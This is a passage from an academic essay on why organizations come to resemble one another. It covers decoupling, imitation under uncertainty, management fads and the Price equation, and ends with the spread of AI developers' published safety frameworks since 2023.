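Stronger evidence comes from companies, where researchers can compare an announced policy with later records. From the 1970s on, many large American corporations adopted long-term incentive plans, meant to tie executives' pay to the company's performance. James Westphal and Edward Zajac examined 570 of these corporations in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). A substantial number had adopted a plan but made little or no use of it, and this was more common where the chief executive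 had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac later found that share prices tended to rise when a company announced a plan, even if the company did not then use it.

A company may adopt a policy in good faith and never use it, because it runs out of money or its managers find that the policy doesn't work. Westphal and Zajac's result on powerful chief executives suggests a more calculated failure to follow through, because these executives had the most to lose from a real link between pay and performance and were the most able to prevent one.

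Decoupling makes it risky to measure likeness by counting policies. If twenty firms have the same written policy but only eight follow it, a survey of documents will find no difference between them, even though their practices differ. Records of civil service adoption have the same weakness, since two cities listed as adopters may have had very different systems. According to Anzia and Trounstine, many early city systems covered only certain departments, most often police and fire. Politicians could also manipulate the examinations to get their supporters hired, although they found it harder to dismiss people without cause.

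The review chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* notes that few studies have examined how isomorphism and decoupling are related, so it is still unclear when pressure produces real change and when it produces only paperwork. Decoupling is probably more common where a policy is burdensome to follow and hard for outsiders to observe. Judges also make decoupling easier when they accept a complaints procedure without asking whether it works.

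### How a formal policy can become real

A policy adopted for show can still have effects, because someone usually has to run it. An equal-opportunity office needs a director, who has a budget to defend and a professional reason to want the policy to work. Employees can cite the policy to their managers. Being caught ignoring its own rules may embarrass the organization, and a new leader may take them more seriously than the one who adopted them.

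*The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school that Tim Hallett observed. The school had formally accepted accountability, but its teachers still worked with a great deal of freedom. When a new principal began to enforce accountability standards in the classroom, it caused turmoil among the teachers.

Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly provided broader evidence in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their employment practices. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Measures that made particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, had the broadest effects. Training also worked better in workplaces that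 had taken such measures. An employer may appoint a diversity manager just when it becomes serious about diversity, so that change of attitude may explain some of the effect. But the pattern fits the idea that a policy needs somebody whose job is to carry it out.

Civil service rules had real effects, at least in the federal government. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced merit hiring there and protected employees from political dismissal, but it reached different post offices at different times. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used these differences to study the reform's effects in postal records from over 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905. The reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform prevented much of the usual staff turnover, which is good evidence that they came from the protection against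 dismissal.

In the cities, the reform also gave employees a reason to defend it. When the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, threatened in 1926 to dismiss firefighters to make room for his own hires, he claimed to be bringing the department up to civil-service standards. The firefighters' union said it was ready to protect the men and would probably take legal action. Cities rarely abolished civil service once they had it, perhaps partly because employees were willing to go to court over it.

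## Copying under uncertainty: mimetic isomorphism

Most American states let their cities decide whether to adopt civil service, and a city could adopt it simply because other cities had. DiMaggio and Powell called this kind of copying mimetic isomorphism and expected it where organizations understand their technology poorly, have ambiguous goals or can't easily tell success from failure. A school may not know why one way of teaching reading works better than another. A museum may want both scholarly respect and large crowds. An AI developer that has had no serious accident can't be sure which of its precautions, if any, prevented one.

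DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the less certain an organization is about how its methods lead to results, the more it will model itself on organizations it thinks are successful. They predicted the same for organizations with more ambiguous goals. They also expected organizations in a field to become alike faster when the field has fewer visible models to copy.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes a case that one of them observed, in which a public television station replaced its functional departments with separate divisions on the advice of consultants. The station's executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some services were now duplicated, but they thought it would impress the businesses they dealt with. Their motive was legitimacy rather than uncertainty about what worked. The idea of mimetic isomorphism has therefore covered two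 motives from the start, not knowing what works and wanting to look like a proper organization.

### What organizations copy

A restaurant owner deciding whether to take bookings online could count how many restaurants already do. She could also look at what the most admired restaurant in town does, or find out whether business improved at the places that tried it. Researchers call these frequency imitation (copying what is common), trait imitation (copying organizations with certain features, such as size or prestige) and outcome imitation (copying what appears to have worked).

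Frequency imitation makes common practices more common, whatever their merits. Trait imitation allows one large or prestigious organization to change practices across a whole field. Outcome imitation should eliminate bad practices if organizations can see the results and interpret them correctly.

Copying a successful organization can still go wrong if it works under different conditions from the copier. Posen and colleagues (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, simulated firms that copied the best performer and firms that used benchmarking, which mixes practices from several rivals. Copying the best performer worked better when the same practices suited every firm. When different groups of firms, such as those in different local markets, needed different practices, benchmarking made firms less likely to adopt unsuitable ones.

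### Choosing an investment bank

In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) tested all three kinds of imitation on a single decision. A company that wants to buy another usually hires an investment bank to advise it, and often can't tell in advance how good the advice will be. They examined 539 acquisitions from 1988 to 1993 to find what predicted the buyer's choice of bank. They measured outcome by the premium, the amount earlier buyers had paid above the target's market price. A low premium generally looks like a good result for the buyer.

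All three kinds of imitation occurred independently. Buyers favored banks that many other firms had used and banks that certain kinds of firms had used. They also responded to premiums, but only when the results were very clear. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), buyers more often chose banks with a record of low-premium deals but sometimes hired high-premium banks. Haunschild attributed those hires to the banks being well known and successful.

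Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation, as the theory predicts. Its effect on outcome imitation is less clear. An earlier version of the paper reported that uncertainty did not strengthen outcome imitation, while the published version reports that it strengthened some kinds. According to the Stanford account, buyers were worse at learning from others' results when it was hard to value the target company or judge the bank's skill.

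The finding on frequency is among the better pieces of evidence for mimetic isomorphism because it links copying to uncertainty, the condition that should cause it. Companies may choose a popular bank because it is good, so popularity alone would be weak evidence of copying. Quality less obviously explains why uncertain buyers favor popular banks more, although a buyer whose target is hard to value may want the most capable bank it can get, which could also be the busiest. Choosing a bank is also a small decision, since a company can hire a different one for its next deal without changing any of its core features.

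### Learning, cascades and rivalry

A firm that adopts a practice after seeing good results elsewhere may simply be learning. Outcome imitation is close to such learning, and whether it counts as mimetic isomorphism is partly a matter of definition. Learning and mimetic copying lead to different behavior when the results are bad. Suppose that several hospitals install a new scheduling system and publish figures showing that waits got longer. Hospitals that are learning from results will stop installing it. Hospitals that keep installing it because most others have it are copying in the way DiMaggio and Powell had in mind.

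Economists have described another kind of copying, the information cascade, in which people who see what others decided but not why sensibly ignore their own information. Suppose a practice is equally likely to be good or bad, and each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms decide one after another. Each sees what the earlier firms chose but not their trial results, and follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced.

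If the first two firms adopt the practice, the third can work out that both had good trials. Even if its own trial goes badly, it has two good results against one bad one. The practice is still 70% likely to be good, so the third firm adopts. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have adopted whatever its trial showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every firm after it.

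If the practice is bad, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two trials both mislead. If the two trials disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next two firms. Allowing for these restarts, all later firms end up adopting a bad practice about 16% of the time (0.09 divided by 0.09 + 0.49). If a hundred firms pooled their trials instead, the majority result would almost never be wrong.

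Firms in a cascade copy because they don't know what works, which fits the definition of mimetic isomorphism, but none of them cares about legitimacy. A researcher could separate the two motives by observing how firms respond when private results become public. If one firm in the cascade publishes a failed trial, the next firm whose own trial fails will find the evidence evenly balanced and reject the practice. Firms that had adopted the practice to look respectable would have no reason to drop it as long as outsiders still thought it proper.

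Copying can also give way to adoption based on legitimacy. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) proposes a model in which people adopt an innovation without watching their peers if it already matches accepted ideas of what is proper, and otherwise copy their peers, as in a cascade. Once enough unusual innovations of the same kind have become popular, their conventions become legitimate. If this is right, adoption should depend much more on what peers do while a practice is still unusual than once it is legitimate. The argument is theoretical and offers no evidence that fields develop this way.

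Firms may also copy a rival to avoid losing customers, even when they know exactly what the practice is worth. If one airline stops charging for bags, another may follow even though both will earn less. An AI developer could match a competitor's safety commitment for the same reason. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) likewise separates information-based theories of business imitation, in which firms follow others that seem to know more, from rivalry-based theories, in which they follow to keep up with competitors or to limit competition.

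Whom a firm copies can suggest why it copies. An airline that copies a carrier on another continent is more likely to be seeking information or legitimacy, since it is not trying to keep its passengers from switching to that carrier. If it copies only competitors on its own routes, and continues after seeing the cost, it is probably responding to competition.

Japanese soft-drink makers often launch new products in bunches and duplicate each other's product lines, much more than American ones do. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* used these launches to compare the two explanations. Firms that want to soften rivalry or limit their risk should copy others with similar resources, while firms that want to gather less information themselves should copy those that seem well informed. The results gave some support to both.

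Machokoto and colleagues studied innovation policy at 4,545 American firms from 1968 to 2018. They found that firms' policies moved with those of their peers, and more so where competition was stronger, which is consistent with firms copying because of rivalry. Firms also tended to follow peers that probably had better information, and those that adopted their peers' policies went on to have better innovation results. This looks more like useful learning than empty conformity. But firms in the same industry also face the same new technologies and changes in demand, so some of the similarity may come from these shared conditions rather than from copying.

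### The multidivisional form

The public television station had taken its new structure from big business. In the early twentieth century most large American companies had a single department for each function, such as manufacturing or sales. DuPont and General Motors developed the multidivisional form, in which each product line, brand or region has its own semi-independent division. A head office monitors the divisions and allocates money among them. By 1979 this was the usual structure of the largest American firms.

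The historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1962 that firms adopted the multidivisional structure when they diversified, because a single set of departments could no longer manage so many different products. In *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (1985, reprinted in 2000), Neil Fligstein tested five theories, including Chandler's. In the model that fitted best, firms tended to adopt the structure when they had diversified into related or unrelated products, when their president had a background in sales or finance, and when other firms in their industry were changing their structures.

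Researchers often cite the influence of other firms on the adoption of separate divisions as evidence of mimetic isomorphism. This influence does suggest that diversification was not the only cause, but firms in one industry share customers, technology and legal problems as well as information about each other, so they could have made the same change without copying. The evidence of copying would be stronger if firms with only one line of business, which had little use for separate divisions, adopted them after others in their industry did. The influence of presidents from sales and finance points more towards career background, which belongs to normative isomorphism.

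The case also fits poorly with a strong version of structural inertia, because authority structure is a core feature and a great many large firms changed theirs without failing first. But the process was slow, taking about 60 years.

The pattern of adoption over time does not by itself show that firms copied one another. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* applied a simple model, commonly used for new technologies, to the spread of the structure in two classes of large industrial firms, and the model fitted well. Such models usually assume that each adopter makes further adoption more likely, which produces an S-shaped curve in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But the same curve can appear without any copying if every firm adopts the structure when it reaches a certain size and most firms reach that size in the same middle decades.

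### Success stories and management fads

Firms that look only at the results of the most successful firms can still adopt useless practices. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulated firms that copied their most successful peers whenever their own performance disappointed them. The firms adopted and abandoned innovations in waves, even when the innovations were worthless.

A simplified example, with numbers that are not Strang and Macy's, shows how this can happen. In a group of 100 firms whose profits depend entirely on luck, ten use a worthless practice. There is a 10% chance that one of those ten will be the year's most profitable firm. If one is, and the 40 firms with the worst results then copy it, the number of users rises from 10 to about 46, since about four of the 40 already used the practice.

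Next year's leader now has a 46% chance of using the practice too, simply because 46 firms use it. If the leader does use it, the practice will spread further. If not, about 18 of the 46 users will be among that year's 40 worst performers and will drop the practice when they copy the new leader, leaving about 28 users. These firms drop it because of their own poor results, whether or not any other firm has done so.

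In Strang and Macy's simulations, innovations with a modest positive effect produced the cycles that held up best across different assumptions about how managers decide. This makes sense because a slightly useful practice turns up among the top performers more often than a worthless one, but many of its users will still have a bad year and drop it. If the practice helped a great deal, few users would be disappointed. A rise and fall in popularity is therefore poor evidence that a practice was useless.

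A simulation can show that copying success stories is enough to produce fads, but not that it causes them in real industries. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) checked the model's assumptions against reports by managers on benchmarking teams, which study other companies for ideas. As the model assumed, the managers started from a problem, focused on performance and relied heavily on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so Strang and Still revised the model to have firms imitate a corporate elite. Outcome and trait imitation are therefore hard to separate in practice, since managers may assume that whatever an admired company does must have worked.

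In *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, Strang, David and Akhlaghpour model the consultants who sell management techniques as limited in much the same way as their clients. Both look for the secret of success by copying whichever of their peers is doing best. On this view, management techniques can come in waves even if consultants are not exceptionally persuasive.

### How much of the claim survives

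In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how researchers had used the 1983 paper. They found that articles in leading journals had given mimetic isomorphism far more attention than coercive or normative isomorphism. Researchers had often inferred it only from the spread of a practice, typically by showing that organizations were more likely to adopt the practice once more of their peers had. Legal pressure, a powerful customer or a shared profession could produce the same result.

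*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* points out that many empirical studies also reversed the theory. They treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion, the spread of a practice, whereas DiMaggio and Powell had presented diffusion as a way organizations become isomorphic. A study that attributes the spread of a practice to "isomorphism" still has to explain why each organization adopted it.

The spread of the multidivisional form supports Mizruchi and Fein's complaint. In *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations*, Palmer and colleagues (1993) studied firms that adopted the form in the 1960s and tested the institutional account in more detail. They concluded that coercive and normative pressures did much to spread it in that decade. A researcher who had only counted earlier adopters could easily have called the same process imitation.

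The more modest claim, that organizations copy each other and do so more when they are unsure, is better supported. Haunschild and Miner's study of acquisitions supports it, and *Intra- and Inter-organizational Imitative Behavior* found something similar when Japanese firms chose how to enter foreign markets. Later entrants tended to follow the methods of earlier ones, even after the study controlled for the costs that economists use to explain such choices. A firm's own experience of investing changed how much these institutional influences mattered. There is much less direct evidence that organizations copy to look legitimate, since few studies observe motives.

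Copying does not always make organizations alike. In *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, Fang and Denrell (2021) simulated firms that mainly copy the top performer. If one firm starts ahead and stays there, the others mostly see and copy its practices, but if several firms are evenly matched, the leader keeps changing and the others encounter a wider range of practices. By this reasoning, mimetic isomorphism should be strongest in an industry with one lasting leader.

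Firms also copy selectively. *When mimicry leads to divergence* argues that most models of diffusion treat a firm as a single decision-maker that either adopts a practice or doesn't, though its internal structure affects which parts of a competitor's strategy it imitates. Two firms that copy different parts of the same rival can end up less alike than before. A firm may also have a reason to avoid resembling a rival, as the small specialist breweries did. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts mimetic isomorphism with this kind of divergence under competition, which ecologists call competitive exclusion.

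## How to tell the mechanisms apart

In his 2023 lecture, Powell attributed similarity among organizations to selection where competition is fierce and performance decides who survives. In other settings, he attributed it to institutional isomorphism only if the field is well structured and at least one of three conditions holds: organizations answer to the same regulators, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professions promote or certify particular ways of working. These conditions correspond to coercive, mimetic and normative isomorphism, respectively.

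Many industries meet both sets of conditions, so it makes more sense to apply Powell's conditions to one feature at a time than to a whole industry. Restaurants, for example, compete hard and often close, but they also answer to the same health inspectors. If we took Powell's statement literally, we would attribute their similarities to selection and ignore the inspectors. The law may explain why every restaurant kitchen has a separate handwashing sink, and competition may explain why so few restaurants still have tablecloths.

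Both kinds of pressure can also act on the same feature. Selection and imitation both helped spread the partner-associate structure among the Dutch accounting firms that Lee and Pennings studied. In such cases, a researcher can still ask how much each contributed and which came first.

### Where the predictions differ

Knowing only that a practice spread isn't enough to choose between the explanations. The table shows what to expect if each one acted alone.

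| Explanation | Who has the practice | Order | Effect on survival | When the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive selection | Mainly firms that had it from the start | Its share rises as firms without it close or shrink | Firms with it last longer or grow faster, even while it is rare | It fades slowly, as firms with it lose their advantage |
| Coercive isomorphism | Everyone under the same law or dependent on the same funder | Soon after the demand, and only as far as the demand reaches | Firms without it suffer where someone enforces the demand | Firms drop it if it is costly and nobody inside defends it |
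| Mimetic isomorphism | Firms that can see earlier adopters, especially unsure ones | After the firms they watch | Little or none | Firms drop it when the firms they watch do |
| Normative isomorphism | Firms that employ members of the profession | Along with training, hiring and professional meetings | Little or none | It lasts until the profession teaches something else |
| Common cause | Everyone exposed to the same shock, including firms with no contact | At about the same time, whoever moved first | Depends on the shock | Each firm drops it when its own need ends |

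The order in which organizations adopt a practice can distinguish imitation from a common cause. Suppose most hospitals in a region start requiring masks during the same outbreak. If they are copying each other, a hospital that has patients with the disease but doesn't know about the others' policies should be slow to act. If they are all responding to the outbreak, it should act at about the same time as the rest. Comparing organizations across legal borders can help detect coercion. For example, American cities under a state mandate adopted civil service much sooner than cities in states without one.

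Effects on survival are harder to interpret. Firms with a practice may last longer because it improves their work, because customers avoid firms without it, or because well-run firms are more likely both to adopt it and to survive. Evidence from the years when the practice was still rare and no outsider expected it can help. If adopters already survived longer then, legitimacy probably wasn't the reason.

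The last column offers some of the best evidence, but it is seldom available in time to be useful. It can also mislead, because a practice adopted under coercion can outlast the law that required it. A factory that installed a filter to comply with a rule may leave it running after the government repeals the rule, only because removing it would cost money.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that divides the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. One part comes from differences in survival or growth between members, and the other from changes within members. Price worked on biological evolution, but his equation applies to any population whose members a researcher can follow from one date to another.

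Let z be 1 for a firm that has a practice at the start and 0 for a firm that doesn't, and let Δz be the firm's own change by the end. Let w be 1 if the firm survives and 0 if it closes. With a bar for the average over all the firms at the start, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term is the selection term, and its covariance is positive if firms that began with the practice survived more often than the others. The second term adds up the changes that surviving firms made. Its E also stands for an average over the starting firms, but firms that closed contribute nothing because their w is zero.

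In this invented example, four of ten trucking firms require drivers to rest after a certain number of hours. Over five years, two of the other six adopt the rule, two continue without it and two close. Revenue is in millions of dollars.

| Group | Firms at start | Firms at end | Revenue at start | Revenue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the rule throughout | 4 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| Adopted the rule | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
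| Never had the rule | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Closed without the rule | 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 100 | 100 |

The share of firms with the rule rises from 4 of 10 (40%) to 6 of 8 (75%). If no firm had adopted it, 4 of the 8 survivors (50%) would have had it. Closures therefore account for 10 percentage points of the rise and adoption for the other 25. The equation gives the same answer. Average survival is 0.8 and the covariance is 0.08, so the selection term is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10. Two of the ten firms changed from 0 to 1, so the adoption term is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

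Weighting by revenue means counting each firm in proportion to its starting revenue and setting w to its ending revenue divided by its starting revenue. The share of revenue going to firms with the rule rises from 40% to 80%. Without adoption it would have reached 70%, so selection now accounts for 30 percentage points of the rise and adoption for only 10.

It is better to count firms when studying how managers came to accept the rule, and to weight by revenue when studying why most freight now travels with rested drivers. The latter happened mainly because firms with the rule took over their rivals' business.

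The basic equation links every firm at the end to a firm at the start, so it must include a further term for new firms. If two new firms open with the rule, the share of firms that have it at the end is 8 of 10 instead of 6 of 8, an increase of 5 percentage points. Ecologists would normally treat foundings as part of selection, although the founders may have copied the rule from existing firms.

The length of the period also matters. If one of the closed firms had adopted the rule in the second year and gone bankrupt in the fourth, a calculation over all five years would miss the adoption, while year-by-year calculations would include both the adoption and the later loss of an adopter. Annual data are therefore much better for this purpose than two surveys five years apart.

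The equation is true by arithmetic, so it can't show what caused either term. Even if the two closed firms failed because a local factory shut down, the selection term would still be 10 points. The adoption term combines firms that obeyed a law, copied a rival, hired a safety manager or reacted to the same accident. Separating these causes requires the other evidence in the table of predictions.

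### Adopting out of fear

Firms may also change because they expect to fail if they don't. Suppose a large retailer gives work to all ten trucking firms and announces that it will drop any firm without a rest rule. The six firms without one write a rule within a month, and none of the ten closes. The selection term is zero, and adoption accounts for the whole rise from 40% to 100%, even though the six firms acted only because the retailer could have put them out of business.

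The firms' adoption of the rule is coercive isomorphism because the retailer demanding it is a customer they depend on. If they had adopted it for fear of losing business to safer rivals, they would have been adapting to competition. Either way, the threat of failure may have mattered even if no firm failed. A researcher could check whether the firms that sold most of their services to the retailer adopted the rule first, which would suggest coercion. If several firms adopted it soon after a firm without the rule went bankrupt, that would suggest the bankruptcy had frightened them into changing. The equation would attribute only the bankrupt firm's closure to selection, and would miss this effect on the other firms.

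The opposite mistake is to treat every closure as evidence of inefficiency. A trucking firm may close because it lost its licence, or because it looked improper and banks wouldn't lend to it. Its closure would count as selection in Price's sense, but the cause would be institutional.

### When legitimacy affects survival

In *Institutional Linkages and Organizational Mortality* (1991), Baum and Oliver studied this overlap by examining the failure of child-care organizations in metropolitan Toronto between 1971 and 1987. They compared organizations that had ties to government and community institutions with those that didn't. Such a tie might involve looking after children whose fees the city paid.

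Centers with such ties were more likely to survive, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. Competition in Toronto therefore seems to have made outside support more important. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Powell's conditions, because if institutional pressures mattered only where competition was weak, the ties should have become less valuable as competition increased.

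Haveman and David report that ties to powerful state bodies reduced failure rates among small and young centers, which are normally the most vulnerable. Ties also affected how risky it was for a center to transform itself. Ecologists expect such changes to raise the risk of failure, but institutional support could protect a center from some of the damage.

The study does not establish why the ties helped. They probably brought money and clients as well as legitimacy, and the city may have preferred centers that were already well run. But Baum and Oliver found that the benefit depended on how legitimate outsiders considered the tie, which suggests that more than money was involved. They studied survival rather than similarity, so their results don't show that the centers became more alike. They concluded that trying to prove one theory superior should not keep researchers from studying how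 the two interact.

According to Singh and Lumsden, other research from the same period found that voluntary organizations had a significantly lower death rate if they gained outside legitimacy and support. Glenn Carroll and Yangchung Paul Huo found that political turmoil affected how many local newspapers opened and closed but not how many copies they sold. Customers, suppliers and competitors influenced sales more than openings and closures, so a newspaper's survival was a poor guide to its success with readers.

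Research on voluntary social service organizations found that government programs and policies influenced how many organizations opened and closed. Both favorable and unfavorable policies also made existing organizations change their features more often. One policy could therefore contribute to both terms of the Price equation, and a researcher who attributed the selection term to ecology and the term for change within organizations to institutional theory would split that policy's effects between the two theories.

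### Following rivals or avoiding them

Haveman (1993), in *Follow the Leader*, studied imitation and competition in a single decision by asking what drew savings and loan associations, American lenders that mostly financed homes, into new markets. She took from ecology the idea that firms would enter a market more often as more firms operated there, until crowding slowed entry. She took from institutional theory the prediction that firms would follow others that were similar to them or successful.

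Haveman found that savings and loans imitated large and profitable firms. Evidence that they imitated firms of their own size was limited, and came mainly from large firms copying other large ones. Entries into a market rose with the number of successful firms already there, until competition outweighed the attraction and entries began to decline.

A common cause could explain part of this. A change in interest rates or regulation might make a market attractive to everyone, and large, profitable lenders might enter first because they had the money. Smaller firms would then seem to follow them even if they had decided independently. Haveman's finding that firms responded more to some kinds of firm than to others makes a common cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

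Selection was also changing the industry. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, lists 3,993 federally insured savings and loans in 1980 and 2,949 in 1988, a fall of about a quarter. Between 1980 and 1982, 493 merged voluntarily and another 259 merged under official supervision, which the FDIC counts as technically failures. Many others that might have been expected to close stayed open. In 1985, 705 of the 3,246 remaining associations were insolvent.

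Haveman studied firms' decisions to enter markets, so these exits don't undermine her result. But to explain why the associations of 1988 resembled each other, a researcher would need to know which markets the thousand that had disappeared had served, and whether the insolvent ones had entered new markets in a last attempt to recover.

In *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021) list Haveman's study among many that interpret similar behavior as imitation, and warn that an unmeasured common cause could produce the same pattern. They looked for a case in which imitation and competition would have opposite effects. A 2001 accounting scandal at the energy company Enron led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and Andersen's other clients suddenly needed new auditors.

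The study covers 527 of these clients, all of which moved to one of the four remaining big accounting firms. It defines a client's rivals as the three companies just above it and the three just below it by assets in the same industry. A client that imitated its rivals would choose an auditor that already worked for them. A client that worried about competition would avoid such an auditor, because an auditor learns about a client's customers, investments and research and might leak what it knows.

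Clients showed no sign of following their rivals. The odds of a client choosing an auditor were 17.5% lower if the auditor worked for at least one of the client's smaller rivals. Working for a larger rival made no clear difference. A further analysis of 3,073 companies found that the odds of an existing client leaving its auditor were about 61% higher when the auditor took on one of that client's larger rivals from Andersen. Barnett and colleagues concluded that companies were avoiding or driving out their competitors.

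Both results are significant only at the 10% level, which is weak by the usual standards. Auditing is also an unusually poor setting for imitation, since companies have a good reason not to share an auditor with a rival. In the study of acquisitions, by contrast, buyers followed other firms in choosing an investment bank. The two studies suggest that firms copy more readily when copying doesn't bring them closer to a direct competitor, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

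The design also leaves out a larger similarity, which is that about 92% of the otherwise eligible companies had chosen one of the big four auditors. The study excluded the 46 companies that had moved to smaller auditors and compared only choices among the big four, so it can't show whether the rest imitated each other, wanted to reassure investors, or needed an auditor large enough for the job.

### Colleges that departed from the model

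American liberal arts colleges traditionally teach undergraduates a broad range of subjects, with little emphasis on preparing them for particular jobs. Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986, as student demand was becoming more important. Many of the colleges added professional or vocational programs, contrary to what one would expect from institutional theory.

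Local economic and demographic conditions and changes in what students wanted strongly predicted which colleges changed. The colleges became less alike and generally did not imitate the most prestigious ones. Those that broke with the traditional model did not lose students or fail more often as a result, and many did better.

These results also fit poorly with ecology, because the theory of structural inertia predicts that changing a core feature, such as a college's mission, should be dangerous. The best explanation seems to be the older adaptation view, in which managers notice what their customers want and adjust. Struggling colleges may also have been the most willing to change, which would fit the earlier evidence that change can help poorly performing organizations.

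An institutionalist could object that colleges with vocational programs were conforming to another respectable model, the university with a wide range of programs. Colleges would look more varied while they moved from one model to the other, as American cities did when only some had adopted civil service. The finding that colleges benefited from changing would still hold, but it would no longer show that they could safely ignore outside expectations.

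A later count shows how easily someone could mistake this kind of change for selection. Inside Higher Ed's *Disappearing Liberal Arts Colleges* describes a follow-up study of 212 institutions that David Breneman had classified as liberal arts colleges in 1990. About twenty years later, only 130 still met his criteria, a fall of 39%, but only a handful had closed or merged. Thirty-six had changed their missions dramatically, and others had made the smaller change of adding some professional programs. Many were also putting more research into their courses, according to the University of Washington's *New study suggests liberal arts colleges are disappearing* (2012).

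In the terms of the Price equation, almost all of the decline came from change within colleges, although the totals alone might have suggested that these colleges were closing. The follow-up began with the original 212 colleges, so it does not cover new colleges or others that may have moved towards the liberal arts model.

### What a count of organizations measures

Ecologists also have a measurement problem. In the density-dependence model, growth in the number of organizations of a given form first makes the form more legitimate and later increases competition. But researchers who test the model usually observe neither legitimacy nor competition. They count organizations, estimate how foundings and failures change with the count, and infer the two causes from the shape of the curve.

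Lynne Zucker challenged this inference in a 1989 exchange with Carroll and Hannan, which Singh and Lumsden summarize. She argued that nobody had demonstrated a link between the number of organizations and their legitimacy, which might not rise gradually as a form spreads. Later increases in failures might come from a loss of legitimacy rather than stronger competition, and the Dutch fur industry was a possible example. If the public turns against fur while there are still many fur shops, shops will close just when the model predicts closures from overcrowding.

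Carroll and Hannan replied that institutional theorists had treated legitimacy just as indirectly, and that researchers did not need to observe it. They had a point about their critics, who often inferred imitation only from the spread of a practice. But that means both sides had the same problem. A theory can correctly predict foundings and failures and still be wrong about what causes them.

Singh and Lumsden thought it was more important to ask what else might explain the curves. In the semiconductor industry, early growth in the number of firms may have helped newcomers mainly by letting them learn and copy technical skills. The number of firms would then measure the spread of knowledge. The mechanisms are hard to separate because legitimacy, learning and imitation can all make foundings rise as a population grows.

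A simple count also gives a giant and a tiny firm equal weight. William Barnett and Terry Amburgey studied early American telephone companies and weighted each one by its size. When they included both the count and the weighted measure, they did not find the pattern that density dependence predicts. As with the trucking firms, the conclusion can depend on whether companies are counted or weighted.

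Carroll and Hannan suggested that some studies failed to find the early benefit of growing numbers of organizations because their data began too late. A study of social service organizations, for instance, covered only 1970 to 1982. Singh and Lumsden accepted this as part of the explanation. But some of the telephone studies included fairly early years and still found only competition. Several studies with missing early data also found the predicted pattern for foundings, which is odd if early data are needed to detect it.

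A better test would measure legitimacy separately from the number of organizations. Haveman and David cite a study by Tina Dacin which found that the founding of Finnish newspapers depended on both the number of existing papers and political conditions such as rising nationalism. Nationalism can vary while the number of newspapers stays the same, so its effect is easier to distinguish from crowding. But it is an imperfect measure of legitimacy, because it may also increase demand for Finnish newspapers.

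## Similarity among AI developers: safety frameworks and corporate form

A count of safety frameworks is as indirect a measure as a count of newspapers, but frameworks are public and have dates, so a reader can see which AI developers adopted one, in what order, and what governments were asking of them at the time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.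 All twelve come from companies that made the promise, and METR had already counted twelve in March of that year.

| Date | Developers that published a framework | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| November 2023 | | First AI safety summit, in Britain |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Seoul summit |
| June–July 2024 | Naver, Magic | The EU enacts its AI Act |
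| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| February–March 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI (a draft) | Paris summit |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | | Illinois enacts SB 315 |

The other eight signatories did not keep the promise in full. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026, still found no full public framework at Mistral or Zhipu, now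 called Z.ai. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed.

### What the frameworks have in common

Most of the frameworks call for tighter protections as a model approaches a dangerous ability. The dangers they most often list are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

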